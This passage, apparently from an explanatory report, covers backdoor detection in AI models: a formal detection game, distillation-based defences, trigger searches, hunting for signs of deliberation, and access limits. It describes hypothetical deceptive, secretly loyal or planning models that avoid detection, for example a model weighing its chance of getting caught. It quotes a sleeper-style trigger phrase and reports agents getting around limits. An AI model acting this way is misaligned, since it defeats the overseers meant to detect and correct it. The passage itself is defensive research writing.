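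3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that disagrees with f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender has to say which pair it is.

The defender can examine the function and run it on other inputs, but never sees the other function. Guessing wins half the time.

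The defender gets a particular input because inspecting the model alone can be hopeless. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor that no defender with realistic computing power could find this way. Checking each input as it arrives is easier.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on ε and on how flexible the functions are. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class of functions can produce every possible combination of answers. Suppose each function answers 1 inside a single interval on a line and 0 outside it. Given two points, an interval can contain both, neither, or either one alone, but given three, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so the VC dimension of this class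 is 2. A table with 1,000 entries that can be filled in freely has a VC dimension of 1,000, and for a neural network ARC puts the figure close to the number of parameters.

The defender can win with near certainty if and only if ε is small compared with 1/(VC dimension). Writing d for the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning against the strongest attacker lies between these limits, with 50 per cent as the minimum for both:

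1 − 15dε ≤ chance of winning ≤ 1 − ½(d − 1)ε

For functions with a VC dimension of 1,000, this gives:

| Share of inputs on which f and f* may disagree | Defender can win at least | Attacker can hold the defender to |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| One in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| One in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

The last row describes a table of 1,000 unrelated entries that all come up equally often. The attacker changes one of them, and since the other 999 give no information about it, the defender can only guess. In the first row, the attacker can change so little that the changed answers have to break the pattern of the function's other answers.

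### Distillation plus ensembling

The defender wins by working out what the original function would have answered on the suspicious input. To do this, the defender trains a new model on the suspect function's answers to random inputs, which is called distillation, and runs the new model on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh random inputs to build an ensemble of models, and raises an alarm if their majority vote differs from the suspect function's answer.

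The first row of the table has a VC dimension of 1,000 and disagreement on one input in a million. The proof uses about 200,000 inputs for each new model. If the suspect function has a backdoor, the chance that these include an input on which it differs from the original is at most about 18 per cent. Most of the new models are therefore trained only on answers that the original function would also have given. With 2,000 new models, the chance that a quarter or more were trained on a misleading answer is less than one in 20,000.

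The new models can also be wrong because 200,000 examples don't determine the answer to every other input. In this case, that happens at most 0.5 per cent of the time on average. Voting may not remove these errors, because an input that is hard for one new model may be hard for all of them. These errors account for nearly all of the remaining 1.5 per cent risk.

More examples would reduce the second kind of error but increase the first, so the defender needs ε to be small. For a network with a billion parameters, taking the VC dimension as a billion, the same 98.5 per cent guarantee would require disagreement on no more than one input in a trillion. ARC thinks very small values of ε are plausible in deceptive alignment, because if a deceptive model differed more often from a well-behaved one, the difference would show up during training and further training would remove it.

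### When the defender has limited computing time

The exact method is far too slow to use because its running time grows exponentially. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider defenders that must finish in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast version of the same defence works for classes of functions that a computer can learn in polynomial time.

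But for Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, detection can be infeasible. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build two circuits that differ only on the trigger and scramble both so that a polynomial-time defender does barely better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would nearly always succeed, because the trigger is a tiny fraction of all possible inputs.

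Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce that construction. ARC still takes the result seriously because trained networks are already hard to understand, and a rule could be hidden in one, in a looser sense, without anybody having scrambled it. A defender who had the secret key used in the attacker's construction could easily detect the trigger. The developers of an AI model have no such key, but they can record the whole training process, which ARC thinks might help them in a similar way.

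Defence can also take much less computation than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If each question divides the inputs in half, a path of 20 questions singles out about one input in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs tends to need a long path, so the defender can raise an alarm whenever an input takes one. Christiano and colleagues prove that this works for trees of limited size when all inputs are equally likely. They call it a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer and doesn't need to train anything. Few other mechanistic defences exist, and none yet applies to large language models.

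### When the trigger isn't random

The assumption that matters most for AI safety is that the trigger is chosen at random in the second step of the game. Without this assumption, the attacker could pick any two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. The defender would have no way to tell which function was the original.

The assumption is a reasonable approximation for a saboteur whose method would work with almost any password. It fits less well if the saboteur chooses a trigger to suit a weakness in the model, or if training accidentally ties harm to high stakes, as an accidental treacherous turn would require. The assumption fails altogether for a system that reasons about when to defect, because its trigger is whatever it judges to be a good opportunity.

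The two guard robots show why this could defeat the defence. Suppose the owners train new robots on each guard's decisions, nearly all made with the vault door locked. The robots trained on the lookup robot's decisions learn to obey orders. When asked what they would do at an unlocked door, most say they would stay on patrol, and their disagreement with the lookup robot exposes it. But if the planning robot learned to want gold because this kind of training tends to produce robots that want gold, the new robots trained on its decisions may want it too. If so, they would all choose to steal it, and no disagreement would alert the owners.

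ARC itself points out that training a new model from scratch may recreate whatever made the first one deceptive. Other ways of finding a more "normal" version of a model could also favour models that plan, since planning is a general strategy that works in many situations. So a defence proven to work against random triggers may fail against a system that plans.

Copying can also pass on a tendency directly. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment in which a model passed its preference for owls to another model through sequences of numbers. Both models had the same base model, as a suspect model and its distilled copies might. This is a risk for the defence even if neither model plans, although a preference for owls is far simpler than a plan to defect.

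### Searching for a trigger

Many defences against backdoors try to reconstruct the trigger. Kwon gives the example of Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers. For each possible label, it looks for the smallest change that would make the classifier give that label to any picture. Suppose most labels need changes to thousands of pixels, but a patch of 30 pixels turns every picture into a "stop sign". That patch is probably close to a planted trigger. Investigators don't need to know the trigger or the payload in advance.

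A search for a language model's trigger can find phrases close to it without setting off the hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a sleeper-style model with a trigger that contained the word "deployment". Phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest among the suspected triggers, but none of them set off the behaviour. Investigators with these results would have had a strong clue about the trigger but no demonstration of the behaviour.

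Other triggers don't require an exact match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful responses, as the duck phrases did in Saxena's experiment. An approximate search is therefore more useful against these triggers than against an exact password.

Investigators who find a trigger's signal inside a model may still not know how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models switch from English to French or German. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features prevented it. In a similar model, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the trigger's signal travelled separately from the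 model's ordinary representations of language. A search for early signs of French would have missed it. By analogy, a search for thoughts about deception could miss a reflex that doesn't involve such thoughts.

### Searching for deliberation

Kwon argues that reconstructing a trigger won't work against a model that judges for itself when to help its principal, because no consistent feature of the input leads to the harm. But such a model has to keep considering whether to act, so it may leave evidence even when it decides to do nothing.

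For instance, a loyal model helping write a contract might consider adding a clause that favours its principal, then decide that a lawyer would notice. The finished contract would be harmless. Investigators might still find a remark in the model's written reasoning that the clause would be too risky, or internal signs that it was estimating its chances of getting caught. Kwon also suggests checking the probabilities the model gave to actions it didn't take. If it repeatedly gave some probability to favouring one company and none to favouring that company's rivals, that would be a reason to investigate further.

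Planning is currently easiest to find in a model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues say that today's models struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing down their plans. They don't expect this to last, because future models may do more of their reasoning internally or in a form that people can't read. A detector developed only on written plans might then fail without anyone noticing.

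A fixed conditional policy leaves no evidence of deliberation, since the model never considers whether to act. A model that deliberates about a hidden goal only after a trigger appears may also show no such evidence if investigators test it beforehand. They would need to search for the trigger first and then for the planning it starts.

| Defence | Fixed act | Triggered planner | Full-time planner |
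|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | Can work if the search gets close enough | Can work, but the trigger alone won't reveal what the model would do | Little to find |
| Distillation plus ensembling | Promising if the trigger is close to random | Promising if the trigger is close to random | May fail, because the copies may plan too |
| Looking for deliberation | Little to find | Possible once the trigger is present | Possible even when the model does no harm |
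| Limiting access | Limits the damage | Limits the damage unless the model finds a way round | Limits the damage unless the model finds a way round |

### Defences that don't depend on the answer

Limits on access don't require anyone to know why a model would do harm. If the guard robot can't open the vault without a second key, it can't take the gold, whether it is following a rule about doors or a plan to steal. Knight Capital's $2 million limit could have stopped Power Peg almost at once, without anyone first working out what was wrong with the software, if the firm had connected the limit to the system that sent the orders.

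Kwon recommends strict access controls around the training of new models. A loyal model can help its principal in many ways, but it can pass on its loyalty only by affecting the data, code, weights or instructions that shape its successors. Developers can restrict and monitor access to those few things. The same controls would hinder a saboteur who wanted to plant a simple backdoor, and a complete record of changes would help investigators trace a rule that arose by accident.

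Requiring a person to approve irreversible actions should also help against both kinds of system, provided the person has time to check and understands what the action would do. A system with a fixed policy can't adapt when the person refuses, but a planner can try to persuade the person, disguise the request or find an action that doesn't need approval.

Limits therefore have to be stronger against planners. OpenAI's agents, for instance, repeatedly got around theirs in the Hugging Face incident. A limit that the model can change, or that another model enforces, may give little protection. Kwon warns that if a loyalty has already spread, the monitoring models may have it too. Developers who can't tell a reflex from a strategy would do better to design their limits for a strategist. They would also do well to search for triggers, because a model with a fixed rule could pass every test for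 scheming and still do harm within the access it has.
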